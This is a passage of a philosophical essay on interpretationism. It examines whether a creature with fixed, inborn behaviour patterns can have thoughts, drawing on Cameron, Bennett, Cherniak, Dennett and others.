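# When interpretable behaviour counts as thought: fixed patterns, learning and responsiveness to reasons

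## What interpretationism claims and what the dispute is about

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a being has a thought if and only if an interpreter could make sense of the being as having that thought, based on its behaviour and surroundings. "Thought" here covers any state that is about something, such as a belief, desire or intention, and a thinker is a being that has thoughts. The best-known interpretationists are the American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

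Suppose that human visitors to another planet find an octopus-like animal in its ocean. Most of the time it drifts near the surface or feeds along the sea bed. When a giant sea spider approaches, the animal swims upwards, where the spider, which is quick but can't leave the bottom, can't follow. When a sluggish eel approaches, it swims quickly away in the opposite direction. When a shark-like predator approaches, which is fast and can go anywhere in open water, it heads for a certain plant whose branches the predator is too large to enter. The visitors can easily explain the first escape by saying that the animal notices the spider, wants to stay alive, and believes that the spider can't follow it up, but does it really believe that?

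The case comes from Cameron (2013), *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis supervised by the philosopher Jane Heal. We can add that the animal has had these three escapes since it hatched, and that nothing that happens to it ever adds a fourth or changes the three it has. Its behaviour still makes excellent sense. Interpretationists and philosophers with related views disagree about whether that is enough for thought, or whether a thinker must also learn, assess its own reasoning or hold itself to standards.

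### The two claims

Cameron builds interpretationism from two claims. Her Availability Claim, stated above, is that a being has a thought if and only if it can be interpreted as having it. The interpreter may use facts about the being's environment, its interactions with that environment and its other behaviour, but not facts about what happens inside its thinking apparatus. The Rationality Claim is that all thinkers are, in some sense, rational.

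The word "interpretable" must be defined broadly, because people forget their dreams and a paralysed person may think a great deal without moving. Cameron therefore counts a subject as interpretable if its actual situation and actions provide enough evidence of the thought, or if at least one suitable counterfactual situation would.

Cameron rejects the old behaviourist claim that a statement about someone's mind translates into a statement about behaviour. A desire for ice cream can show itself in countless ways, depending on what else the person wants and believes, so an interpreter has to work out many thoughts together. She allows that a particular belief may be a particular brain state, and may cause what people ordinarily take it to cause, so long as the state's inner nature is not what makes it a belief. She concedes that "supervenient behaviourism" would be in some ways a fair label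 for her view, but avoids it because it would put people off.

Davidson reached a similar view through language. A listener who doesn't know a speaker's language needs to know what his words mean to find out what he believes, but she also needs to know what he believes to find out what his words mean. Davidson's solution is for her to assume that the speaker is basically rational, hold his beliefs constant on that assumption, and work out the meanings from there. Davidson calls this assumption the principle of charity. He later claimed, in a paper for a 1981 congress in Stuttgart, that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes.

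Dennett starts from prediction. One could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but the machine is far too complicated for either to be much use in practice. Treating the computer as an opponent with beliefs and desires works better. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. By 1979 he held that believing something is just being a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

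Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, finds the same bold idea in Dennett and Davidson: it is a priori that an ideal interpreter's verdicts match the facts about what someone believes and desires. But he thinks they have different interpreters in mind. Dennett's interpreter uses the same tacit methods as everybody else, but without lapses of attention. Davidson's has to start from scratch, with records of which sounds a speaker makes in which circumstances, such as the weather. Dennett also applies his method to clams and even thermostats, while Davidson argues that creatures without language cannot think. So although they accept nearly the same idea, they would presumably disagree about whether the animal in the ocean thinks. The idea alone can't settle that question, because the answer depends on what a good interpretation requires.

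### The rival view, and why one might resist it

Many philosophers think that behaviour is only evidence of thought, and that a thinker must have the right sort of internal organisation. Jerry Fodor holds that understanding the mental means positing inner representational systems that use a "language of thought". Ned Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He supports this with an imaginary machine that converses by choosing from a vast store of ready-made replies. On such views, the visitors could watch the sea animal for years and still have something important to find out.

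One reason to resist the view that a belief is a special sort of inner event is that people attribute beliefs to each other all day without ever having observed such an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* gives two standard replies: a person can argue by analogy from her own case, or she can say that other minds are the best explanation of what other people do. Cameron sees problems with both. If thoughts have to be physical states that nobody has checked for in herself, a person may not have a secure case of her own to argue from. The appeal to best explanation does better, but it leaves everyday beliefs about minds open to refutation by brain science, however unlikely that seems. Paul and Patricia Churchland embrace that possibility and argue that common-sense psychology already looks like a poor theory. If being a thinker is instead a matter of being able to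 behave in the right ways, people often already have the evidence they need. Cameron doesn't present this argument as conclusive, and it isn't, because someone could accept that beliefs about minds are as fallible as beliefs about electrons.

The other attraction is that an interpretationist needn't exclude a being because its insides are unfamiliar. Block calls wrongly denying minds in this way "chauvinism". In an earlier version of Cameron's story, the aliens can talk, and the visitors trade with them, enjoy their company and make friends. Then a scientist looks inside an alien's head and finds nothing like the workings of a human brain, and perhaps no inner regularity at all that matches the outer behaviour. Cameron finds it implausible and very unfair to conclude that the aliens never had a thought and that nobody need honour the trade agreements.

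She seems right about the trading partners, but that example is persuasive because of a long history of conversation and friendship, which an animal that bolts for the plants when a shark turns up lacks. The argument gives good reason to think that strange insides shouldn't disqualify a being that otherwise behaves like a thinker, but it doesn't establish how much behaviour that takes. Jonathan Bennett, Heal, Richard Moran and Davidson answer that question by proposing extra conditions. Cameron thinks that an interpretationist could adopt any of these conditions without requiring a particular inner organisation, because each concerns either behaviour or a thought that behaviour could reveal.

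### Why an interpreter needs rationality

Cameron shows what interpreting involves with the example of someone who throws a ball at a classmate. The throw might be an invitation to play, an attack or a mistake. They are standing near a basketball court, which makes an invitation more likely. But once we learn that the thrower cares a lot about his social status, that the classmate has very little, and that people keen to enforce the local pecking order are watching, it looks more likely that he wants to annoy the classmate. At each stage, the interpreter guesses at the thrower's reason and tests the guess against everything else he does and seems to believe.

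The method works only if a subject's experiences, thoughts and actions are systematically connected. If any experience could produce any belief, and any set of beliefs and desires could produce any action, no amount of observation would narrow down the possible interpretations. Cameron calls whatever supplies these connections "rationality". She requires fairly little of it, adapting Christopher Cherniak's idea of minimal rationality, on which a thinker does some, though not all, of what its beliefs and desires make appropriate. She also insists that the Rationality Claim can't be an empirical discovery about thinkers, because to collect evidence about how people reason, a researcher must already understand what they are saying and doing, and so must already have interpreted them.

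As Cameron acknowledges, that still leaves a gap between a creature's behaviour being coherent in a way that an outsider can describe by citing reasons and the creature having reasons of its own and acting on them. A behaviour *accords with* a reason if it is what the reason favours, whatever the explanation. A creature *responds to* a reason if it does what the reason favours because the reason favours it. Suppose a current happens to lift the sea animal off the bottom just as a spider arrives. The movement accords with the animal's reason for going up, but the animal isn't responding to anything.

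Repetition helps to tell the two apart. Cameron imagines someone moving a knight around a chessboard. If he always moves it two squares one way and one square across, observers will be inclined to say that he is responding to the rule. If he also moves it in many other ways, they will doubt this even when a move happens to be legal. But regular success is only evidence, since something other than the rule might explain it. The animal with three inborn escapes is a hard case for this reason. The spider's approach explains why it goes up, so its success isn't luck. The dispute is about whether it goes up because the approach is a *reason* to or whether the approach merely triggers the movement, and whether behaviour could show any difference between these.

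### Three demands that are easy to confuse

A pattern here is a regular way of going from situations to behaviour. It is dynamic if experience changes it, whether through learning, new ideas or criticism of past reasoning, and static otherwise. A static pattern can be complex: the sea animal has three escapes, but it could have had three hundred. The animal can also keep taking in new information, such as where the nearest plants are, as long as the way it gets and uses that information stays fixed. If it found that dark shapes in murky water are usually harmless and began to discount them, its pattern would have changed.

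People who think a static pattern is too little for thought may be asking for any of several things:

- that the pattern change with experience;
- that the pattern be subject to norms of reasoning, meaning standards by which a step in thought is better or worse;
- that the subject itself grasp those norms, or intend to follow them.

These do not always occur together. An animal that veered a little further left after every sting would have a pattern that changes with experience, but no standard of good reasoning would apply to the change. Norms can also apply to a pattern that never changes. If the animal with fixed escapes flees into the plants from a harmless fish, it has made a mistake by the standard of its own goal of staying alive, and it may keep making that mistake for the rest of its life. An animal that learns to ignore such fish has improved by that standard, and it can do so without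 any idea that reasoning can be done well or badly.

According to Cameron, Bennett holds that a thinker must be disposed to seek information and to revise how it forms its belief-like states in the light of past experience. Moran holds that being subject to norms is not enough, and that a thinker must intend its behaviour and reasoning to conform to them. That condition alone does not require the pattern to change. Heal requires both change and grasp. Her thinker has a general notion that some steps in reasoning are better than others, and shows it by taking an effective part in asking about and assessing them. Davidson requires a grasp of the difference between how things seem and how they are. A rat that revises its habits and seeks information might well meet Bennett's condition but fail the other three, so showing that thought requires learning would not show that it also requires self-assessment.

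### Who was answering whom

Bennett came first, with *Rationality: An Essay Towards an Analysis* in 1964 and *Linguistic Behaviour* in 1976. Cameron takes his conditions about learning and information-seeking from the later book. Davidson's remarks on the idea of error are in essays he collected in 1984 and 2001.

Moran's *Interpretation Theory and the First Person* (1994) argues against Davidson and Dennett, and against the wider assumption that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is part of a theory for explaining other people's behaviour. He thinks this assumption fits badly with how people speak of their own states of mind. Heal makes a related criticism in her essay collection *Mind, Reason and Imagination* (2003), where she argues that philosophers have modelled judgements about minds too closely on judgements in natural science. She sees other people as fellow creatures to talk and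 cooperate with, as well as things whose thoughts one might predict. She also criticises Dennett for setting a standard of rationality so demanding that human behaviour doesn't come close to meeting it.

Moran and Heal were both replying to the interpretationists, but it is much less clear whether either was replying to Bennett or to the other. Cameron herself compares the proposals in 2013, and she reports no exchange between their proponents on whether a fixed pattern is enough. She raises problems for several of the conditions but declines to choose among them, on the ground that different notions of thought may suit different purposes.

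## What a fixed pattern of behaviour must show to support an interpretation

Before she considers any of the extra conditions, Cameron concludes that an interpreter needs two things from a subject. The subject must get some things right, and its reasoning must show some regularity, including in its mistakes. The sea animal with three inborn escapes might meet both requirements without ever learning anything. But its escapes might be better explained without reference to what it wants and believes. So a defender of fixed patterns has to show both that such a pattern can be good enough to interpret and that nothing simpler accounts for it.

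### Why unused ability isn't enough

One could require even less than Cameron does. People often reason badly, but one might say they are rational because they *could* reason well. Cameron's treatment of hidden thoughts seems to invite this view. She allows that a paralysed person has thoughts that he would show if he could move, so one might also allow that someone has a belief that he would use sensibly if he reasoned better.

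Suppose we say that a driver believes the bridge ahead is closed. He hasn't seen a sign, been told or worked it out from anything else. He is late and knows another route, but he drives towards the bridge and tells his sister to go the same way. We add that he could have used the belief, though he never does.

Cameron finds beliefs like this implausible and distinguishes them from hidden ones. A spy who knows about the closure might also drive towards the bridge to mislead whoever is following her, which makes sense once we know her purposes. The paralysed person's stillness makes sense too. But crediting the driver with the belief doesn't help us make sense of anything, and Cameron thinks beliefs belong to a scheme that people use to make sense of each other.

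The argument only excludes beliefs with no sensible connections at all. Someone may go forty years without using the date of a battle, but he did one thing right in learning it from a teacher. The argument also won't persuade anyone who thinks that a belief is an inner state and that making sense of people is just one use for the idea. For an interpretationist, however, it means that a thinker must actually achieve something. The sea animal meets this requirement because it does escape.

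### How much a thinker has to get right

Success alone is not enough to support an interpretation either. Cameron considers the view that rationality is just thinking and acting in ways that achieve one's goals reasonably well, given one's resources. The sea animal does that, but it would also do so under the following interpretation. When the spider approaches, the animal thinks that it is safe, wants to survive, believes that the plants are dangerous, decides for these reasons to swim forwards at top speed, and as a result drifts gently upwards.

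Requiring the animal's beliefs to be true doesn't help much, because an interpreter needs to know how thoughts lead to one another and to action, as well as how things turn out. The animal might see the shark, correctly recall an eel from last week, deduce a law of physics, decide to do something unrelated to the shark, and so end up among the plants.

Cameron takes most of the missing connections from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how rational a creature has to be to have beliefs and desires at all, a question he took up again in a 1986 book. He calls an action *apparently appropriate* for a creature if, according to its own beliefs, the action would tend to satisfy its desires. An inference is apparently appropriate if, again by the creature's own lights, drawing it would help it to choose such actions. With these definitions he can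 state an ideal condition and a much weaker one for each part of rationality:

| | Ideal condition | Minimal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The creature takes all the apparently appropriate actions and no others | It takes some of them |
| Inference | It draws all the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate, and no others | It draws some of them |
| Consistency | It removes every inconsistency that arises among its beliefs | It sometimes removes some |

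The minimal conditions include a limit on mistakes. Without this limit, a creature that moved at random would qualify as having any set of beliefs and desires, because it would eventually do some of the things appropriate to them.

Cherniak argues that having beliefs requires some rationality, but not perfect rationality. In one of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes finds a hidden photograph by having Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", because he expects its owner to rush to save it. If having beliefs took no rationality, Holmes could predict nothing from what she believes. If it took perfect rationality, he would have to conclude that she has no beliefs, since she is sometimes forgetful and careless. Cherniak adds that no finite creature could be perfectly rational, even with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. Since people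 do predict each other from their beliefs and desires, the requirement must lie between these extremes. That seems right, but the argument doesn't settle how much rationality is needed.

None of the conditions requires a creature's behaviour to change, so a creature could meet all of them with responses it was born with. Cherniak makes this point about how a creature selects its inferences. Something has to guide it towards useful inferences and away from pointless ones, such as going from "p" to "p and p" and then to "p and p and p". It can't always reason about which inferences to draw, or it would never get started, so much of the guidance must come from mechanisms that involve no reasoning. Cherniak allows that these may be learned habits of thought or products of natural selection. He also counts acting appropriately, where beliefs and desires cause the action in the right way, as a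 kind of inference, so a creature without language can meet the inference condition.

### Where the beliefs come from

These conditions exclude the interpretation that the animal thinks it is safe and drifts up by luck, because it wouldn't be doing what makes sense given its beliefs. But Cameron points out that many silly interpretations still meet the conditions. An animal that mistook the spider for an eel, and was wrong about where eels can go, would swim up. So would one that hoped to impress a mate. With strange enough beliefs and desires, it could be trying to arrange clothes in a wardrobe or steal a car.

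Cherniak mostly deals with what a creature does with its beliefs once it has them. Cameron therefore adds that a thinker must sometimes form the right beliefs given its surroundings. For example, when a spider scuttles out from behind the plants towards the animal, the visitors start by assuming that the animal has noticed the danger, because they have seen spiders eat other animals that stayed where they were. Cameron considers requiring instead that some of a thinker's actions satisfy its desires, but she sees no good way to make this precise. If purely mental actions count, an interpreter may never see the successful ones, but if only visible actions count, a completely paralysed cosmologist isn't a thinker.

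The same problem comes up in the study of animal behaviour. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, notes that if we may choose an animal's beliefs and desires freely, we can explain anything it does. We could say, for example, that it climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. Bennett proposes tying beliefs to what reaches the animal's senses, and assuming that its basic desires change slowly or for reasons we can observe, as when it has just eaten. A fixed pattern helps here, because if the way an animal forms beliefs from its surroundings never changes, what an interpreter learns about that process on one occasion still holds later.

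### How many is "some"?

Heal objects that "some" is ambiguous. It could mean a certain proportion of the inferences a thinker makes, perhaps half or a quarter, or it could mean the more obvious ones. People also expect far more of a professor than of a three-year-old. If the standard shifts in this way, and rationality is what makes a state a belief, the professor and the child may not have beliefs in the same sense.

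Cameron replies that the interpreter shouldn't decide beforehand how much a subject gets right. The interpreter finds this out while working out what the subject thinks, and counts the subject as right wherever possible unless there is a reason not to. "Some" then means enough to interpret the subject, whether it is the child or the professor.

The presumption that a creature gets things right also deals with the puzzle of which beliefs make an action apparently appropriate. If all of the creature's beliefs count, contradictions among them will make the notion of apparent appropriateness unclear. Counting only the beliefs it acts on is also a problem, because it might happen to act only on those it formed in ridiculous ways. With the presumption, an interpreter can take the creature to be acting on sensibly formed beliefs until something suggests otherwise.

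This gives "some" a single meaning, but it makes the account circular. Cameron brought in rationality to explain how interpretation is possible, and now the required amount of rationality is whatever makes interpretation possible. An interpretationist can accept that, since she never promised to define thought without mentioning interpretation. But then we can't use the minimal conditions to decide a doubtful case. Someone can agree that the sea animal gets enough right for us to interpret it and still doubt that it thinks.

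### Regular mistakes and occasional ones

A minimally rational creature must manage some inferences, but no particular one. So when it does something odd, an interpreter may not know whether it has succeeded at one thing or failed at another. Cherniak's solution is a *feasibility ordering*, which ranks inferences by how hard the particular subject finds them. Cherniak (1983) also argues, in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, that we can't properly understand how rational someone's actions are without a satisfactory theory of their memory.

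Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, argues that a philosophical theory of rationality has to develop together with empirical knowledge, and that to attribute beliefs sensibly we need to know the relevant features of the agent's cognitive architecture. This seems awkward for interpretationists, because an interpreter would need findings about how a subject thinks before she had interpreted anything it did, and some of these would be facts about its internal workings, which interpretationism doesn't let her use.

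Cameron answers that the interpreter works out the ordering of steps by difficulty while she works out what the subject believes and wants. If the subject rarely takes a step that would often be useful, and takes it only when it has time to spare, then the step is hard for it. If it does well on problems with few facts to combine and worse as the number grows, its working memory is small. The interpreter only has to assume at the outset that the subject is fairly consistent, and a creature with a fixed pattern of behaviour easily meets that condition. If an animal flees from the same harmless fish every time, the interpreter can treat this as a standing weakness in how it recognises sharks, and the mistake even makes the animal easier to interpret.

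But not all mistakes are regular. In another of Cameron's examples, Nick notices that his glands are swollen, reflects that glandular fever would make them swell, and concludes that he has glandular fever. He has criticised this fallacy many times. If he never commits it again, his mistake belongs to no pattern, so the interpreter has to allow for patterns with exceptions.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how a pattern can be real although it has exceptions. He prints six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row repeats ten black dots and then ten white, which gives five black squares, but he adds random noise, more in some pictures than in others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it's shorter to send "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". He counts a pattern as real if any description of the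 data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody ever thinks of it.

A pattern can contain many errors and still shorten the description of a picture. If each of 900 dots has a chance p of being the wrong colour, recording the errors takes, on average, at least 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits. That's about 420 bits if a tenth of the dots are wrong and 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes the full 900, so mentioning the squares saves nothing. Nick's fallacy is like one wrong dot in an otherwise clean picture.

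Heal's complaint about Dennett's demanding standard applies here too. She takes his pattern to be perfect rationality, and argues that human behaviour doesn't show it even imperfectly. In the dots example, this would mean there are so many exceptions that no squares remain. Cameron agrees about perfect rationality, but replies that her account doesn't need it. Her account requires each individual's behaviour to show some pattern, which the interpreter finds by observing that behaviour. Anyone with moderately steady habits of reasoning will fit their own pattern much better than any finite creature fits perfect rationality.

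That seems a good reply to Heal, but it leaves the regularity requirement very easy to meet, since almost everything that works reliably shows some pattern. Requiring that the behaviour get things right also excludes less than one might hope. Bennett observes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that one can say a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing its switch will make it so, and closes the switch. If a fixed pattern is to count as thought, something has to distinguish it from the thermostat's behaviour.

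### Goals, information and leopards

Bennett's *Cognitive ethology* (1983), a commentary on a paper by Dennett about interpreting animals, sketches a theory of what behaviour must be like to show beliefs and desires. It starts with goals. On a first attempt at a definition, G is an animal's goal if, for any action A within its powers, the animal does A whenever it is built and placed so that doing A soon will get it G shortly afterwards. An animal whose goal is eating, for example, climbs when climbing will get it food and kills when killing will.

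No real animal does an action A whenever A will bring it a goal G. If you arranged to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it would go hungry, because it has no information about the arrangement. Bennett therefore says that the animal does A if it *registers* that doing A will bring it G. Registering a fact means having that information, and belief is one kind of registration. He isn't confident that he has correctly identified which kind, but he thinks this matters much less than the structure of the theory.

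Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards, because whenever there are signs of a leopard, it does something that gets it away. We then discover that every time, a certain smell reached the animal, which a chemist can define without mentioning leopards, and the animal made the same kind of movement, which we can define by the muscles involved. A stimulus-response rule like this links an input to a movement, both described physically, without referring to goals or evidence. Bennett thinks that if one such rule covers all the episodes, we should give up the explanation in terms of leopards and escape, because it explains nothing further.

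He proposes testing which explanation is right by giving the animal evidence of leopards other than the smell, and by putting it where it must escape some way other than climbing. Suppose there are four signs of a leopard: the smell, the sight of a spotted coat, a growl, and the alarm calls of birds. Depending on where it is, the animal must climb a tree with branches too thin for a leopard, crawl into a narrow crack in a rock, or drop from a clifftop to a ledge just below. That makes twelve combinations of sign and place. An animal whose only response is to make climbing movements at the smell does the right thing in one of them, while an animal that takes in all four signs and does whatever it registers as a way to escape does the right thing in all twelve.

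The animal also has to notice where it is. Bennett says it would be "just magic" if the same stimulus led sometimes to climbing and sometimes to crawling, always appropriately. Differences in what the animal does have to depend on differences in what it perceives, but different perceptions can lead to the same behaviour. An animal that gives the same warning call in response to a great variety of signs may well think that there is a predator about, because only the variety of signs matters. This lets Bennett answer an objection from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who thought it wrong to deny that a creature catches flies on purpose merely because it has only one way of catching them.

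Bennett also allows for error. The animal only has to be in surroundings that its senses can't distinguish from ones where the movement would work. If it crawls into the crack when it sees a leopard-skin coat, this still counts as evidence for the goal. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, similarly describes an animal that acts for reasons as one that has no single fixed response to what it perceives and can try other means to the same end when one fails.

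### How many rules would do the same work?

If each stimulus-response rule links a complete situation to a movement ("that smell plus a tree, so climb"), matching the goal explanation takes twelve rules, one for each combination of four cues and three places. Reducing these to three, one for each place, would require each rule to begin "on the smell, the coat, the growl or the bird calls". But these cues have nothing physical in common. They belong together only because each is evidence of a leopard, and a stimulus-response rule can't be stated in terms of evidence.

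A more economical design uses seven rules. Four take the animal from one of the signs to a state of alarm, and three take it from alarm and a place to a movement. The saving grows with the number of signs and places, so ten of each need twenty rules instead of a hundred. But this design gives the animal a state that arises from whatever indicates a leopard and leads to whatever gets the animal away from one, which is very close to registering that a leopard is near. Bennett himself says the reason to suppose there are cognitive states is that without them we face a "horrendous clutter" of separate links between input and output.

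Bennett gives no exact number of rules at which the goal explanation becomes the better one. In the 1983 commentary, he says that a single physical rule defeats it, and that perhaps two or three do. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he treats the question as a matter of degree. Talk of thoughts and wants is ruled out when one mechanism underlies the behaviour and welcome when thousands do, while in many cases in between it is "permissible but not very good".

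The sea animal seems to pass Cameron's two tests but may well fail Bennett's. Three rules seem to cover everything it does about predators: it goes up to escape the spider, away from the eel, and into the plants to escape the shark. It has to steer for the plants from different directions, but Bennett counts a mechanism with a few adjustable settings as a single mechanism. He says the same of a chameleon that aims its tongue at wherever the fly is.

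The visitors could test the animal further before giving up on it. They could stretch a net overhead and see whether the animal heads for the plants when a spider comes, or hide the spider and let only its smell through. If the animal copes with many such changes, three rules won't be enough to describe it. It could cope using abilities it has had since it hatched.

Even if every movement in all twelve leopard cases has a physical explanation, the goal explanation isn't just a stopgap until the physiology is finished, because the two explanations capture different regularities. Bennett imagines a physiologist who knows an animal's brain almost perfectly and predicts that it will go towards a tree and make climbing movements. Unless his knowledge is complete, he can't tell whether the animal will quite reach the tree or hold on tightly enough, so he can't predict that it will improve its chances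 of escape. Someone who knows only what the animal wants and thinks may be able to predict that it will improve its chances, without knowing whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

### Should the lower explanation win?

It's less obvious that we must give up the goal explanation when a single physical rule covers the same behaviour. Bennett's reason in 1983 is that the physical explanation is more basic and uses more widely applicable concepts. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he uses this point against Dennett, arguing that Dennett wouldn't credit thermostats with thoughts and wants if he accepted that talk of them must unify otherwise disparate episodes. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett goes further, saying that the intentional account of the thermostat is false.

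That last step does not seem to follow, because an explanation can be shallower than its rival, or not worth giving, and still be true. Bennett appeals to how people would react if they learned that one simple mechanism controls the chameleon's tongue: "Oh, so that's all it was!" Many probably would say this, but some would still think that the chameleon wants the fly.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, gives a better account of the preference for lower explanations. He had accepted for years that we should always choose the lower of two explanations that fit, but he now says that "no deep truth" lies beneath the rule. If two explanations predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is correct, and if they predict the same behaviour, we should prefer the simpler one, as we would in any subject. The simpler one is often the lower one, but not always. He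 describes an animal that gives the same cry in response to dozens of kinds of stimulus. The longer the list grows, the more reason we have to look for a single explanation that covers every case, such as that the animal thinks a predator is near.

This fits the leopard case. The smell rule and the goal explanation predict different behaviour in eleven of the twelve combinations, so we can test them by watching the animal. A preference between them matters only if no observation could decide, as with a thermostat that responds to a single quantity and can do a single thing. There the physical rule is as short as the intentional one and assumes less. When there are dozens of rules, the goal explanation is simpler. So Bennett's preference is justified, but only as an application of the general preference for simple theories, and it does not support a general suspicion of explanations that use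 beliefs and desires.

An interpretationist can use the test too, though Bennett doesn't fully share the interpretationist's view. He sometimes states the test in terms of whether there is one mechanism inside the animal, known or unknown, and in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he says that our concepts of belief and desire probably put some limits on the inner route from input to output. Cameron's interpreter can't look inside the animal, but she can look for a stimulus-response rule by changing the animal's surroundings and watching what it does, because such a rule concerns what reaches the senses and how the body moves.

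### Inborn patterns

Bennett wrote in 1983 that whether a stimulus-response pattern is hard-wired or learned is "quite irrelevant" to whether it supports attributing a belief. A monkey that has learned from a bad experience to climb when it smells a leopard, and does nothing else about leopards, has no better claim to a belief about them than a monkey born with the same response. Dennett had suggested that acts show intelligence when we can't plausibly put them down to conditioning, training or habit. Bennett objects that this doesn't explain how training that needs no thought differs from learning that does. Bennett's 1983 remark counts against the idea that learning turns a reflex into a thought, but it doesn't show that an inborn pattern can amount to thought.

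The best evidence for that is a passage in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* about animals that Bennett calls "behaviorally frozen". They use a vast number of different mechanisms to pick up and act on all kinds of information about how to get what they are after, but experience never changes any of these mechanisms. If a way of getting food starts to bring something unpleasant instead, they keep using it. Bennett bets that there are no such animals, because so much complexity would be unlikely to evolve without some individual adaptability, and a few relevant changes in their surroundings would kill them. But he thinks they are possible, and that we could explain and predict their behaviour in terms of their goals.

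Bennett also requires that the collection of useful responses not be a coincidence. Suppose Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and these happen to be the only cities he knows with a ward system. Saying that he hates cities with ward systems sums up his feelings, but it explains none of them and gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next one. An animal's ways of avoiding leopards could be a collection like that. But if the animal has them because they kept its ancestors away from leopards, seeing some of them gives us reason to expect more, and to predict that it will cope with a thirteenth combination. Bennett thinks a designer who gave the animal these responses for that purpose would meet the requirement just as well as evolution.

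This makes an animal's history matter, which is awkward for an interpretationist, who thinks that behaviour and surroundings settle what a creature thinks. A frozen animal that evolved and one that arose by a freak mutation could behave alike in every possible situation, but on Bennett's account only the first animal's goals would explain what it does. An interpretationist could reply that history affects how soon we may assume that a pattern we have only partly seen holds in new cases, but that an animal that would cope with those cases is interpretable whatever its history. This seems the better view for an interpretationist to take.

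Bennett does not say that the frozen animals have beliefs. In his 1976 book he treated educability, his name for the ability to learn from experience, as part of what separates believing and wanting from merely registering facts and having goals, and he still thinks this was right. So on his view a frozen animal can register that a leopard is nearby, and climb the tree to escape it, without believing that a leopard is nearby.

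## Bennett on learning and information-seeking

Bennett sets out two conditions for belief in *Linguistic Behaviour*, educability and inquisitiveness. As Cameron reports them, a creature with genuine beliefs and desires must be disposed to use past experience to revise how it forms registrations, and disposed to seek information.

An animal that can't learn can still hear a growl and register that a leopard is near, but an educable one can also change how it interprets growls. If it moves to a hillside where a harmless bird growls just like a leopard, it may start to ignore growls unless it can also see or smell a leopard.

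Ackerman (1978), in *Jonathan Bennett Linguistic Behaviour*, a critical notice of Bennett's book, says that he includes educability because it helps to ground the notion of belief in behaviour. She adds that he would therefore beg the question if he cited it in his own defence. This needn't worry an interpretationist much, since she already accepts that behaviour and surroundings settle what a creature believes, but anyone who doubts that will want a further reason to include educability.

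Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, comes closer to giving one. The zoologist Donald Griffin had imagined two planes, one with a suicide pilot and one with a heat-seeking device, and suggested that a simple exchange of messages could convince us that one of them had a conscious pilot. Bennett agrees, because the exchange is evidence that whatever is flying the plane would respond suitably to a vast number of signals, and around here only the higher animals have such a large store of responses. But he says that those animals qualify as conscious because of their "flexibility, adaptability, educability", more than the size of that store. A hugely complex hard-wired device might answer messages as the pilot would but be unable to learn anything, and Bennett says it wouldn't be conscious.

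Bennett is discussing consciousness here, but he says that the same difference bears on "mentality". The example shows that complexity and educability are different properties, but not that thought requires educability, because Bennett states his verdict on the device without arguing for it. In the same commentary he warns against generous criteria, arguing that the more easily a thing counts as conscious, the less we learn from being told that it is. That is a reason to want a demanding condition, but not a reason to choose educability over other demanding conditions.

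Bennett also remarks that it makes no difference whether an animal learned a stimulus-response pattern or was born with it. This is consistent with what he says about educability, which depends on what the creature could still change, not on where its responses came from. A dog that learned a trick as a puppy might later lose the ability to learn anything. Its trick would still be a learned response, but the dog would no longer be educable.

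### Testing for the two dispositions

In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) raises a test for educability while discussing experiments on young roosters by Peter Marler's team at Rockefeller University. A rooster that saw an apparent predator was most likely to give an alarm call if the next cage held a female of its own species. It was less likely to call if the cage held a male, and it almost never called if the cage was empty or held a bird of another species. So the call isn't a simple reflex set off by predators. But Marler told Bennett that the rooster could see into the next cage at the time, so the call could still be a hard-wired response to the two sights together.

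Bennett wanted to know whether, when the cockerel had only indirect evidence about its neighbour, experience could change what it took as evidence of a hen, and whether its calling would change to match. One could test this by putting a screen between the cages and playing a certain tone whenever a hen was behind it. If the cockerel came to give alarm calls when it heard the tone and saw a predator, and stopped once the tone no longer went with hens, it would have revised its way of registering hens. Bennett guessed that further work would reveal only slightly more complicated hard wiring.

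We can adapt Bennett's theory of goals to inquisitiveness. An animal that turns its head at every noise gains information, but the movement may be a reflex. Finding out whether a leopard is near is one of the animal's *goals* if it does whatever it registers as a way to find out. It might sniff the air in the dark, climb a rock when the grass is tall, and keep still to listen when the wind drops, with no single stimulus-response rule covering all of these. It should also search less when it already has the information, or when nothing it wants depends on the answer.

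### Can a fixed function learn?

If a static pattern is any pattern that a fixed function describes, then even the behaviour of a very open-minded person who learns throughout life would count as static. Let *h* be everything that has happened to a creature so far, *s* its present situation and *a* what it does next. If the same history and situation would always produce the same act, then *a* = F(*h*, *s*) for some function F. If chance plays a part, F can give the probability of each act. In either case, F stays the same however much the creature learns.

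It would be too broad to call a pattern dynamic whenever what the creature does depends on its history as well as its present situation. Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, describes how the Tunisian desert ant finds its way home by dead reckoning. Each time the ant turns, it combines the direction it has been going, which it gets from the polarisation of sunlight, with an estimate of how far it has gone. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, home is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. Its next step depends on its whole journey, but the way it works out its position could stay the same all its life.

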